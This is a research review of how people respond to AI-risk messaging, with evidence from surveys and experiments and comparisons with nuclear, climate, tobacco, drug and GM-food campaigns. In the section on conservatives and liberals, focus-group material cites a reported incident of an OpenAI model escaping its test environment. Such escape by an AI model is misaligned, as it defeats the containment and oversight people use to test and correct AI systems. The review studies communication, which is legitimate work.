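The ranking was fairly consistent. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about jobs did well, but people in the foundation's focus groups rarely saw jobs as a political matter, even though they cared a great deal about them. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

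This ranking has some support from Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends a preregistered trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to material on different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. A month later, the computer scientist Andrew Ng described a large British study in which the extinction message failed, while messages about AI warfare, environmental damage, job loss and child safety worked well. This may be the same trial, but Ng gave no full reference, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026).

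### Why might extinction be a weak message?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their results count against some of the explanations more than others.

Their first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they hold on to their existing beliefs and reject the message. But the theme of children also brought death to mind, and it still came second. People in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction. A reminder of death doesn't seem to be enough to make a message fail.

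The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the first year's amount would predict that it will be only 11 times as large. People who think about AI this way would find a sudden leap in its abilities unrealistic. This explanation is plausible, but participants in the test didn't predict growth, and the test didn't compare messages that explained exponential growth with messages that didn't.

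The third is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This fits the overall ranking best, since most people have a job or know a child, but it fits the details less well. The messages about jobs and children appealed most to people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. Messages about children also came second among people without children. Perhaps people respond to harms they can easily picture, whether or not they face them themselves.

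A simpler possibility is that people don't find extinction believable. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones, and if people think two dangers are about equally serious, it's reasonable for them to act on the likelier one. In another survey, Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction most often said that other problems mattered more (36%). Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. These answers suggest that campaigners need to give people better reasons to believe in the danger, as well as avoid mentioning death. They don't rule out a fear of death, though, because people may not recognise it in themselves.

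### What works with conservatives and liberals

In Engagious's focus groups, warnings from AI company leaders didn't persuade conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment made it believable to them. Distrust may be one reason the warnings failed, since most American voters don't trust AI company leaders to act in society's interests (Johnson, 2026, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*). But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because liberals found the same leaders fairly convincing.

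Engagious recommends a four-step message that worked with men and women on both sides. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the escaped model, moves on to future catastrophes, and ends with specific rules. The firm had expected to need the current problems first to earn the audience's trust, but it had not expected to need a real incident as well. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, so many people may not yet know the best evidence for the danger.

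Conservatives and liberals differed more over government than over AI. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them. Conservatives were more worried about China getting advanced chips, and some of the men feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

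The firm also found that some arguments about present harms are unpersuasive. "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. People may also reject a message that seems to criticise them. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, slightly more so with liberals.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This finding comes from small groups, not a survey, but it fits the broad support for regulation in polls.

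### Fear and hope

The tone of a warning may matter as well as its subject. In an experiment for a master's dissertation, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or, in the control group, no article. All three explained that people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. One described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

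The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by persuading readers that regulation could work. Readers also found the frightening article less credible.

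This explanation is less certain than the effects. The researcher assigned the articles at random but not the emotions, and people who already favoured regulation may have been quicker to feel afraid. The study also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could have affected the results. The finding about whether regulation can work is probably the most useful to campaigners, because a message that describes a terrible danger and no way to reduce it may leave people worried but with nothing to support.

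### Should a campaign start with extinction?

Some campaigners still put extinction first. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children instead. They hope separate worries about AI will merge into one cause, much as air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment".

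They also argue that laws against present harms can reduce catastrophic ones. Suppose a government responds to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring companies to test their systems before release. Testers would at first look for harm to vulnerable users, but the same law and staff could later be used to look for dangerous abilities. Governments could extend independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections in a similar way.

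Opponents of this approach fear that it will lead to the wrong laws. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it could produce only age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public without addressing loss of control. American politics offers a partial example. By March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Donald Trump was accepting some regulation in response to public anger, with gestures towards child safety and protection from rising electricity prices. He still aimed for rapid AI development and American dominance. A campaign could count this as a success only if it cared about children or electricity for their own sake, rather than as a way to slow AI down.

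In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng strongly disagrees with people who fear extinction but says he respects them when they are sincere. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. His objection is partly unfair, because someone can honestly worry about both jobs and extinction, and every campaign has to choose what to say first. But Trippenbach and colleagues go further. They acknowledge that the story of one teenager's suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, yet they consider these stories useful for raising AI's salience "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners who follow that advice may increase concern by making people's understanding of the risk less accurate.

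Those who want to talk openly about extinction can point out that people may rank it below other AI risks and still support action to prevent it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that by working behind the scenes, the movement left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill. That is a reason to speak to the public, but not necessarily to start with extinction.

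The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a campaign can start with jobs and still mention extinction. The four-step message that Engagious recommends raises catastrophe in its third step, so its audience learns what the campaigners fear. But a 60-second advertisement, like the Future of Life Institute's about children and workers, rarely has room for all four steps.

How much this matters depends on the policy a campaign wants. People supported the six measures Engagious tested without any fear of catastrophe, so a group that wants only those may not need to mention extinction. But the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI want to stop companies from building superintelligence, which none of the six would do. In the dissertation experiment, the frightening article raised support for a pause more than the hopeful one did, which suggests people need to believe in a grave danger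 before they will back such a drastic step. None of these studies tested whether worry about jobs or children would also persuade them to back it.

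## What did earlier campaigns about risky technologies achieve?

Films and campaigns about earlier dangers usually left people more worried, at least for a while, but few changed people's behavior for more than a few months. Campaigns against smoking are the main exception. Researchers followed some of these audiences for a month, a year or longer, but they have rarely done so with people who saw warnings about AI.

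### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the Midwesterners who live through it. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the nuclear weapons debate prepared for the broadcast. Groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear arsenals obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Supporters of deterrence feared that the film would overwhelm people and turn them against American policy. Both sides assumed that viewers would absorb the images and act on them.

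Many Americans already saw nuclear war as a serious danger. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of one in their lifetime at one in three on average, and in national polls about 70% rated their own chance of surviving one as poor. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, found that people seldom worried about it and that most did nothing beyond telling pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze. Fiske compared the public to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and carried on with normal life. Similarly, polls on AI show that most people are concerned about its threat to human survival, but few rank it as the most important political issue.

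The film's clearest effect was that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war, though this wore off within several weeks. People who hadn't watched also thought about it more, so the publicity probably mattered at least as much as the film.

Viewers also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of a nuclear war, including food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival. This change is closer to a gain in understanding than most effects of films are. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had claimed that people could easily survive a nuclear war, and one had said everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around" to dig shelters.

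Fiske reports that more than a dozen studies measured views on policy issues such as arms control and defence spending, from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect. Support for a freeze had little room to grow, because 77% of Americans already wanted one if the Soviet Union took part. The film also didn't discuss what governments should do.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast, and looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. They found that the film had not started a new movement against nuclear weapons. Unexpectedly, it had a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, whose military build-up the nuclear freeze movement opposed. Reagan's own reaction suggests how fear could lead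 a viewer to support a stronger military. In a diary entry quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, he called the film "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed", but he took it as a reason to keep a strong deterrent.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the opinion polls had missed something by concentrating on policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People had become less keen to survive a nuclear war and less confident that their own actions could help prevent one, yet more likely to say they intended to do something about it. Fiske's review found no change in people's confidence in political action, so the evidence on that point conflicts. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms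 talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which may have contributed to these changes.

People took modest action, calling an antinuclear telephone number given on television and contacting groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information.

### A disaster film about climate change

In the Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and suddenly brings on a new ice age. In an essay also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz describes national surveys of Americans taken a week before the film's release and three weeks after. Among people who had seen it, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers also supported climate policy more and were more likely to say they would change their behaviour.

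People chose whether to see the film, so part of this gap may have existed beforehand. Leiserowitz allowed for demographic and political differences, but prior interest in the climate is harder to rule out. A British survey of the film's audience suggests prior interest wasn't a large problem. Only 5% had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer.

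About 10% of the US population saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) found that many Americans were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it. This helps explain why people could express high concern but still give the issue low priority.

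Some of what the film's viewers learned was probably wrong. They were more likely than other people to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. Scientists were debating what would happen to Atlantic currents, but the sudden freeze in the film was fiction.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports the British survey of 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, taken before and after they saw the film. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 26% gave a higher one and 12% a lower one. But after the film, the audience rated their likelihood of experiencing climate change in their own lifetimes slightly lower (5.32 on an eight-point scale, down from 5.55).

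The film made people more anxious about the danger but also made it harder for them to believe in. In a discussion group a month later, one viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Fictional scenarios of AI takeover could have the same effect, especially if it isn't clear which parts are based on real tests or incidents.

Straight after the film, 44% of the Norwich audience said they would do more about climate change. Only 11 people came to the discussion groups a month later, too few to show whether the rest had done so. Some of the 11 had recycled more but found it hard to think of anything else to do, and one said the feelings fade as daily life takes over.

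Campaign groups had hoped to reach people while they were interested. Leiserowitz describes research with Hart that found higher than usual traffic to climate websites from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two scientific institutes put their pages online on the day of the release, so they missed the first week of extra visitors.

### What people bought after *An Inconvenient Truth*

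Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) explained the evidence for climate change and called on viewers to act. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, tested its effects on a cinema audience and on students. Watching it increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern, and their willingness to cut their emissions. In the second of the two studies, however, this willingness did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

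Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used sales records instead of surveys. A carbon offset is a payment towards a project that reduces emissions, such as planting trees, to make up for the buyer's own. Jacobsen obtained a list of the 1,389 US postal areas where cinemas had shown the film, and records of 12,902 offsets sold by one non-profit, Carbonfund. He then compared sales in areas within 10 miles of a showing with sales farther away:

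ln(offsets per person) = α + γ₁ × Close + γ₂ × Close × Film + month effects + error

Close is 1 for areas within 10 miles and 0 for other areas. Film is 1 in June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its money, and 0 in other months. The term γ₁ captures the lasting difference between near and distant areas, and the month effects capture anything that changed sales everywhere, such as Christmas. The term γ₂ measures the extra rise in sales near cinemas while the film was showing. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage effect is e^γ₂ − 1.

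If sales rose by 20% in distant areas and by 80% near the cinemas, the film's effect would be 1.8 ÷ 1.2 − 1, or 50%. Jacobsen's actual estimate was 49.5%.

This is strong evidence for a real film under ordinary conditions. Sales in the two kinds of area followed similar trends before the film opened and after it closed, and the estimated effect was larger within five miles of a showing than between five and ten. By the fifth month it was close to zero. The offsets covered a year, so buyers who remained convinced could have renewed them the following summer, but there was no sign that they did. (Carbonfund didn't send a reminder when an offset expired, and one might have helped.)

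The percentage also makes the effect sound larger than it was. Jacobsen calculates that the film led to 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. If every other seller had the same increase, the extra offsets would have matched one year's emissions from about 5,500 American homes.

A film can have more effect by changing public opinion than by changing what its viewers buy. In June and July 2006, the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50%, according to the Pew Research Center. Jacobsen finds it plausible that the film contributed, but a national poll can't show how much. *Attitudes towards CO2 taxation* found that people became much more positive about a carbon tax on petrol between September and December 2006, but it can't separate the film's effect from that of the Stern Review, a major British report on the economics of climate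 change that came out in the same period.

### Audiences that already agreed

*The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British film that mixed documentary with fiction set in a ruined world in 2055, was meant "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". Many of its early viewers were already activists. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema. Of these, 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on climate change, and 36% were actively involved in one.

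Before the film, 82% of them were very concerned about climate change, and afterwards 83% were. But when Howell asked directly whether the film had increased their concern, 52% said "a lot". The five-point scale couldn't record a rise among people who had started at the top, and sympathetic viewers may also have overstated the film's effect. The evidence can't separate these explanations, but an evaluation based only on the direct question would have made the film look very successful.

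The film made people feel more motivated and more able to do something about climate change. Those gains disappeared within 10 to 14 weeks, although some viewers reported changing their behaviour. In *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, Howell (2014) contacted the audience again about 15 months after the film, and 104 replied. The gains in concern and motivation had not lasted, and people had not always carried out their plans. Howell also doubted whether people could reliably say which of their actions the film had caused.

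Campaigns usually compete with opposing messages, and opponents' films may be more persuasive than the campaign's own. Jarrett (2013) describes a small experiment by Tobias Greitemeyer with 97 students in Innsbruck, in which films that cast doubt on climate change influenced attitudes more than films that affirmed it.

*Blackfish* (2013), a documentary about orcas in captivity, is arguably one of the few individual films to have had lasting success. The Conversation's *The truth about inconvenient truths* contrasts it with documentaries whose effects soon faded. The film gave people an easy way to respond, which was to stop visiting SeaWorld. In 2016 the company ended its orca breeding programme, a decision that did not depend on each viewer staying angry for years. SeaWorld also faced pressure from animal welfare groups and regulators, so the film was not solely responsible.

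*The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix film about how social media companies compete for attention, is closer in subject to today's AI documentaries. Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* credits it with starting a global conversation, but the centre worked with the film's director and supplied its main analysis, so this isn't an independent evaluation. A better test would compare viewers with similar people who hadn't seen it, and check months later whether they had changed how they used social media or what rules they supported.

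### Campaigns that ran for years

The American "truth" campaign against teenage smoking began in 2000 with money from a settlement between tobacco companies and the states. Its advertisements attacked the industry for deceiving people. In one, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's offices to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

Some parts of the United States received far more of the "truth" antismoking advertising than others. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) used this variation to estimate the campaign's effect in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall, or roughly 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, to the campaign. The researchers did not assign the advertising at random,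 so other differences between places could have affected the estimate. Still, the estimate concerns a behaviour with serious consequences, across a whole country.

Congress gave the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 to discourage young people from using drugs, particularly marijuana. For *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (2008), Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues interviewed a national sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004, with more than 8,000 in the first round.

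Most of the researchers' analyses of the anti-marijuana campaign found no effect, and the few that did suggested harm. In one round, people who had seen more of the advertisements were later less determined to avoid marijuana, and in another they were more likely to have started using it. Researchers call this a boomerang effect, in which a message makes people more likely to do what it warns against. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the campaign didn't help. Almost everyone had seen the advertisements, so the researchers could compare only heavier and lighter exposure. With so many analyses, a few might also show harm by chance.

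Hornik and colleagues suggest that the constant warnings made drug use seem common. A teenager who sees several advertisements a week about resisting marijuana may conclude that everyone else is smoking it. Another possible explanation is reactance, which is people's resistance to messages they feel are pushing them. A campaign about AI companions could also make the behavior it warns about seem common if it stresses how many teenagers confide in chatbots.

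Advertisements from a newer campaign influenced teenagers without such a reaction, at least for a short time. In *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents*, Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues (2022) tested advertisements from The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign. They randomly assigned 1,514 adolescents, all of whom vaped or were open to vaping, to watch either the campaign's advertisements or neutral videos about vaping once a week for three weeks. Those who saw the advertisements became less open to vaping, and also to smoking cigarettes, which the advertisements hadn't mentioned.

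Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of cause than either national evaluation. But it measured openness to vaping, not whether participants vaped months later, and it guaranteed their attention, which television can't do. Unlike in most experiments on AI warnings, participants saw the messages repeatedly over several weeks.

### When the industry pays for the warning

Tobacco companies also ran campaigns against teenage smoking. In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance* (2006), Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues tested whether the companies' advertisements made teenagers more likely to smoke. They randomly assigned 832 pupils at a Californian high school to watch five advertisements from tobacco companies, five from the non-profit behind the "truth" campaign, or five about drunk driving.

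The pupils rated the companies' advertisements lower than the non-profit's. Their intention to smoke was about the same whichever set they had seen, so the experiment didn't find the boomerang effect the researchers were looking for. But pupils who had seen the companies' advertisements had a better opinion of tobacco companies afterwards.

*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), an earlier survey of American teenagers, was less favourable to the industry. It found that those who had seen Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements were more open to smoking. Teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have paid more attention to the advertisements, so Henriksen's experiment is better evidence of the advertisements' effect.

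AI companies and their backers also fund messages about their own technology, some promoting it and others calling for safety rules. Henriksen's result suggests that evaluators of such campaigns should measure what people think of the sponsor as well as the risk. A company that warns about AI could look more responsible even if its audience learns nothing and no law changes.

The comparison doesn't show that every warning from an AI company is insincere or useless. A tobacco company loses money when teenagers refuse to smoke, but an AI company might support a rule because it fears a catastrophe, because the rule would hurt its competitors more, or for both reasons. The company's audience can rarely tell which of these motives it has. The tobacco advertisements in the experiment also named their sponsors, so the experiment provides little evidence about the hidden payments to influencers that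 journalists have found in AI campaigns.

### Did campaigners exaggerate the danger of genetically modified food?

Campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops began before most people had heard of the crops, and they greatly influenced policy, especially in Europe. Critics say the campaigns frightened people about food that was safe to eat. In two surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of American scientists thought GM food was generally safe, compared with 37% of the public. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

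The sharpest dispute was over Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to supply vitamin A. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter that accused Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks of GM crops and urged it to stop opposing Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, so the critics thought exaggerated fear of the crop also harmed people.

Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking Golden Rice, which was still not on sale after more than 20 years of research, and that a varied diet was a better remedy. Opponents of GM crops also objected to a few companies controlling the seed supply and to farming that relied on weedkillers, concerns that safety tests on food couldn't answer. The National Academies' report gave some support to the concern about weedkillers, finding that weeds resistant to a widely used one had become a major problem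 in many places.

Critics of the campaigns against GM food have the better case on whether the food was safe to eat, while the campaigners have a reasonable case on who controls farming and how. But fear about safety helped the campaigners win support on the question of control. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) found that the people most opposed to GM food scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. The study doesn't show that campaigns caused this, but it does show that people can be strongly concerned, and even confident in their own knowledge, while understanding little.

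Andrew Ng's complaint about AI campaigns resembles the critics' complaint about Greenpeace. Ng's would be fair where campaigners overstated the harm to jobs or children in order to slow the whole technology.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Campaign advisers often recommend repetition, a clear action, a trusted source and policies that support the message. Earlier campaigns offer some support for this advice, but they also show that following it isn't enough.

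| Campaign | Repeated for years? | What it asked people to do | Did policy push the same way? | Lasting change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | No | Nothing specific | No | None found |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | No | Many small changes, listed in the credits | Little at national level | Buyers did not renew offsets |
| "truth" | Yes | Don't start smoking | Yes, through higher prices and limits on smoking | Fewer young smokers |
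| Anti-drug campaign | Yes | Don't use marijuana | Yes, the drug was illegal | None, or slightly more use |

The last two campaigns differ only in the final column. Both repeated a simple request for years, and the law supported both. The difference may come from what the advertisements led teenagers to believe about other people. The "truth" campaign presented smoking as something companies had tricked people into, so refusing a cigarette was a way to rebel. The anti-drug advertisements seem to have suggested that other teenagers were using drugs. Two campaigns can't prove this explanation, but they show that repetition can't make a message work if it gives people the wrong idea.

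A trusted source seems to help, though the evidence for this is weaker. Pupils preferred the non-profit's advertisements to the tobacco companies', but the two sets also differed in style and content. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment, it made little difference whether a text came from a scientist or a journalist. An obvious conflict of interest probably reduces a message's effect more than an expert's title increases it.

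The case for giving people a clear action to take rests partly on research about people who became activists. According to Fiske, antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than other Americans. They stood out because they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens working together could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought the danger was real, but believed they could survive a war but not prevent it. People with the same fear can therefore respond in different ways, depending on what they think will work.

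*The Day After* frightened viewers but left them to work out how to respond. Similarly, some viewers in Lowe and colleagues' Norwich study thought *The Day After Tomorrow* had missed a chance to suggest what they could do. This is consistent with the dissertation experiment on AI, in which a hopeful article seemed to increase support for regulation by persuading readers that regulation could work.

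Supportive policy may matter most because it keeps affecting people after they stop paying attention to a campaign. A smoker who forgets an advertisement still pays more for cigarettes and has to go outside to smoke. Someone who bought a carbon offset after seeing Gore's film had nothing prompting them to buy another. But policy also makes a campaign's effect harder to measure, because taxes, smoking bans and advertising all reduced smoking in the same years.

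### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers had linked smoking to cancer and heart disease decades before the "truth" campaign began, and a teenager who refused a cigarette got most of the benefit. But refusing to use a chatbot does almost nothing to reduce the chance that a company loses control of a powerful AI system. The rules that might reduce that risk would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring them about. Jacobsen notes that people have an incentive to leave this sort of effort to others, which may be one reason why a film that raises concern fails to change behaviour.

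Campaigns about AI must therefore ask for political action, such as contacting a representative or changing a vote, which films have the weakest record of prompting. Smoking is a closer comparison for some of AI's present harms. Parents can keep a child away from companion chatbots, much as they can discourage smoking, and evaluators could count how many children use them.

Health campaigners could correct people who underestimated the danger of smoking, because they knew roughly how many smokers it killed. Campaigners who warn about extinction from AI have no such figure. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, it will also be hard to tell whether the slowdown prevented one.

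Most of the American adults whom campaigners want to warn about AI already use it every week, so telling them "don't start" makes little sense. Most safety groups want limits on how companies build AI and don't ask people to give it up. Those limits take longer to explain than a request to refuse a cigarette.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI, because they too threaten a catastrophe that has never happened, and only governments can agree to limit them. In 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and hundreds of thousands of people marched for disarmament in New York. The freeze never became policy, although Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the treaty. About as many people in the same polls doubted that the Soviet Union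 would keep its word, which is a reason for campaigners to be careful about relying on broad support. Americans who want to slow AI but fear that China won't are in much the same position.

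## Do messages made by young people work better?

Young people often find messages from their peers more engaging, but researchers have rarely shown that such messages change minds more than an adult's would. Nobody has published a test of this for messages about AI. Organisations still fund AI messages made by young people because they hope teenagers who would resist a lecture will listen to each other, and because they think the generation that will live longest with AI should have a say in it.

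### What young people are making about AI

AI4ALL (2026), a non-profit that teaches AI skills, announced in January that it had a $300,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for a project called DEFINE: Our AI Futures. With a partner, it planned to collect more than 100 videos from Americans aged 18 to 24 and produce a documentary, due to premiere in December. The project's public archive opened with 15 works, including essays, poems, visual art and films, according to AI4ALL's *What Does the First Generation to Grow Up Alongside AI Think About the Future?* Their subjects included immigration, creativity and who should answer for the harm AI causes.

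The same foundation gave $300,000 to the Teen Creator Network. Poynter, an American journalism institute, launched the network in March 2026 through MediaWise, its media literacy programme. The network's members, aged 13 to 20, explain the news and debunk false stories on social media, and AI is only one of their subjects.

For the *AI Awareness Project*, young advisers to the National Association for Media Literacy Education (NAMLE) filmed street interviews with teenagers in New York and California about what AI can do. They compared the teenagers' answers with those of experts they interviewed and found "major misconceptions", but gave no figures. Student journalists are also covering AI, some through the public broadcasters PBS and KQED.

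The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026) gave $1.9 million to 24 groups that young people lead or help to lead. Some work on AI and others on privacy, social media or mental health. The fund says one group, Innovation for Everyone, has reached 70,000 students in 35 countries.

These projects have published counts of works, grants and students reached, but none has published data on whether its work changed what anyone knows, believes or does. The evidence has to come from other subjects, mostly smoking, vaping and climate change. It differs for the young people who make a message, the peers who see it, and the parents and lawmakers it is supposed to reach.

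### What the makers learn

The people who learn most from a video about AI may be those who make it, because they have to research the subject and explain it. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied something similar in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*. They asked 17 American teenagers to get wrong or harmful results from an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions. The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI and tried again.

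The teenagers drew on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of fast-moving trends, which adult testers may lack. After the lesson, they had better-developed ideas about what to test and how. They had to find a fault and explain who it might hurt, which is closer to understanding than anything most campaigns measure.

The study had no control group, and the teenagers had had some practice by their second attempt. The lesson included examples of biased pictures and search results, so some may have just looked for similar ones. Most already had some experience of computing. The study covered a single two-hour session, so it can't show what they remembered a month later.

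Other projects report enthusiasm for involving young people but little measurement of its effects. A group of young people consulted for *What matters to someone who matters to me*, a study of campaigns against abuse, said that "people learn better by doing". In New Zealand, 17 Māori young people filmed clips for 20 messages about food and wellbeing. Christison, Railton and colleagues (2026), in *Rangatahi Youth-Led Dissemination Campaign for Cocreated Eating and Well-Being Guidelines*, set out to evaluate how the campaign ran, not its effects. Kikut-Stein, Givan and colleagues (2024), in *Youth Participatory Action Communication Research*, describe paid internships in which Philadelphia high-school students designed a health campaign, and they list the benefits to the interns as a question for future research.

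### Do peers listen?

The Philadelphia interns chose their own subject, persuading other students to seek help with their mental health. They surveyed 69 local teenagers. Only 20% of those who had recently struggled strongly agreed that they knew who to turn to. A second group of interns then worked with university students to promote a helpline through TikTok-style videos, some featuring popular dances.

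Forty-five teenagers took part in a test of the videos. Some watched three videos and saw a short description of the helpline, while the control group saw only the description. On four-point scales, the viewers were more confident than the control group that they could find help (3.06 against 2.73) and more willing to contact the helpline (2.35 against 1.87).

These averages come from 17 viewers and 23 people in the control group. With so few people, the margin of error is nearly 0.4 points for confidence and more than 0.6 for willingness, so either difference could be due to chance. Even the viewers were, on average, slightly closer to "unlikely" than "likely" to contact the helpline. Kikut-Stein and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of their method and warn against generalising from it.

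A larger sample would have made the result more certain, but it still wouldn't have shown that teenagers make better videos than adults, because the control group read a paragraph of text instead of watching a video. A video by a professional agency might also have worked better than the text.

A much larger study of talks about tobacco has the same limitation. In nine Texas schools, older students designed two 45-minute talks that combined facts about tobacco with their own experiences, such as growing up with relatives who smoked. Pupils in about half of the 107 classrooms heard the talks before a follow-up survey, and the rest heard them later in the year. Popular Science's *Teen tobacco habits show peer pressure can be a force for good* reported that scores for susceptibility to tobacco fell by nearly 40% among pupils who had heard the talks.

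The researchers followed up only a few days after the talks and didn't check whether pupils later smoked. Matthew Farrelly, who led the evaluation of the "truth" campaign, told Popular Science that the study was well conducted but that school programmes typically have no long-term effect. He thought campaigns that teenagers see regularly, such as The Real Cost, worked better.

Some trials have measured smoking itself. *Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being*, a review of reviews, cites a pooled analysis in which the odds of smoking were about 22% lower among young people in peer-led programmes than in control groups. This is good evidence that the programmes help, but it doesn't show whether a teacher with the same material would have done as well.

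### The same message from a different messenger

To test this, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only who delivers it. *Peer-led and adult-led school drug prevention* (2002) combines 12 studies that did this. Peer-led programmes did somewhat better, by 0.24 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average pupil in a peer-led group did better than about 59% of pupils in an adult-led one. But the studies were not of the best quality, and in some of them the adult-led programmes did better.

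*Social Influences Approach To Smoking* describes an experiment in which pupils received training in how to resist pressure to smoke, either with or without peer leaders. Far fewer pupils took up smoking when peer leaders were involved, while training without them had a weaker and more variable effect.

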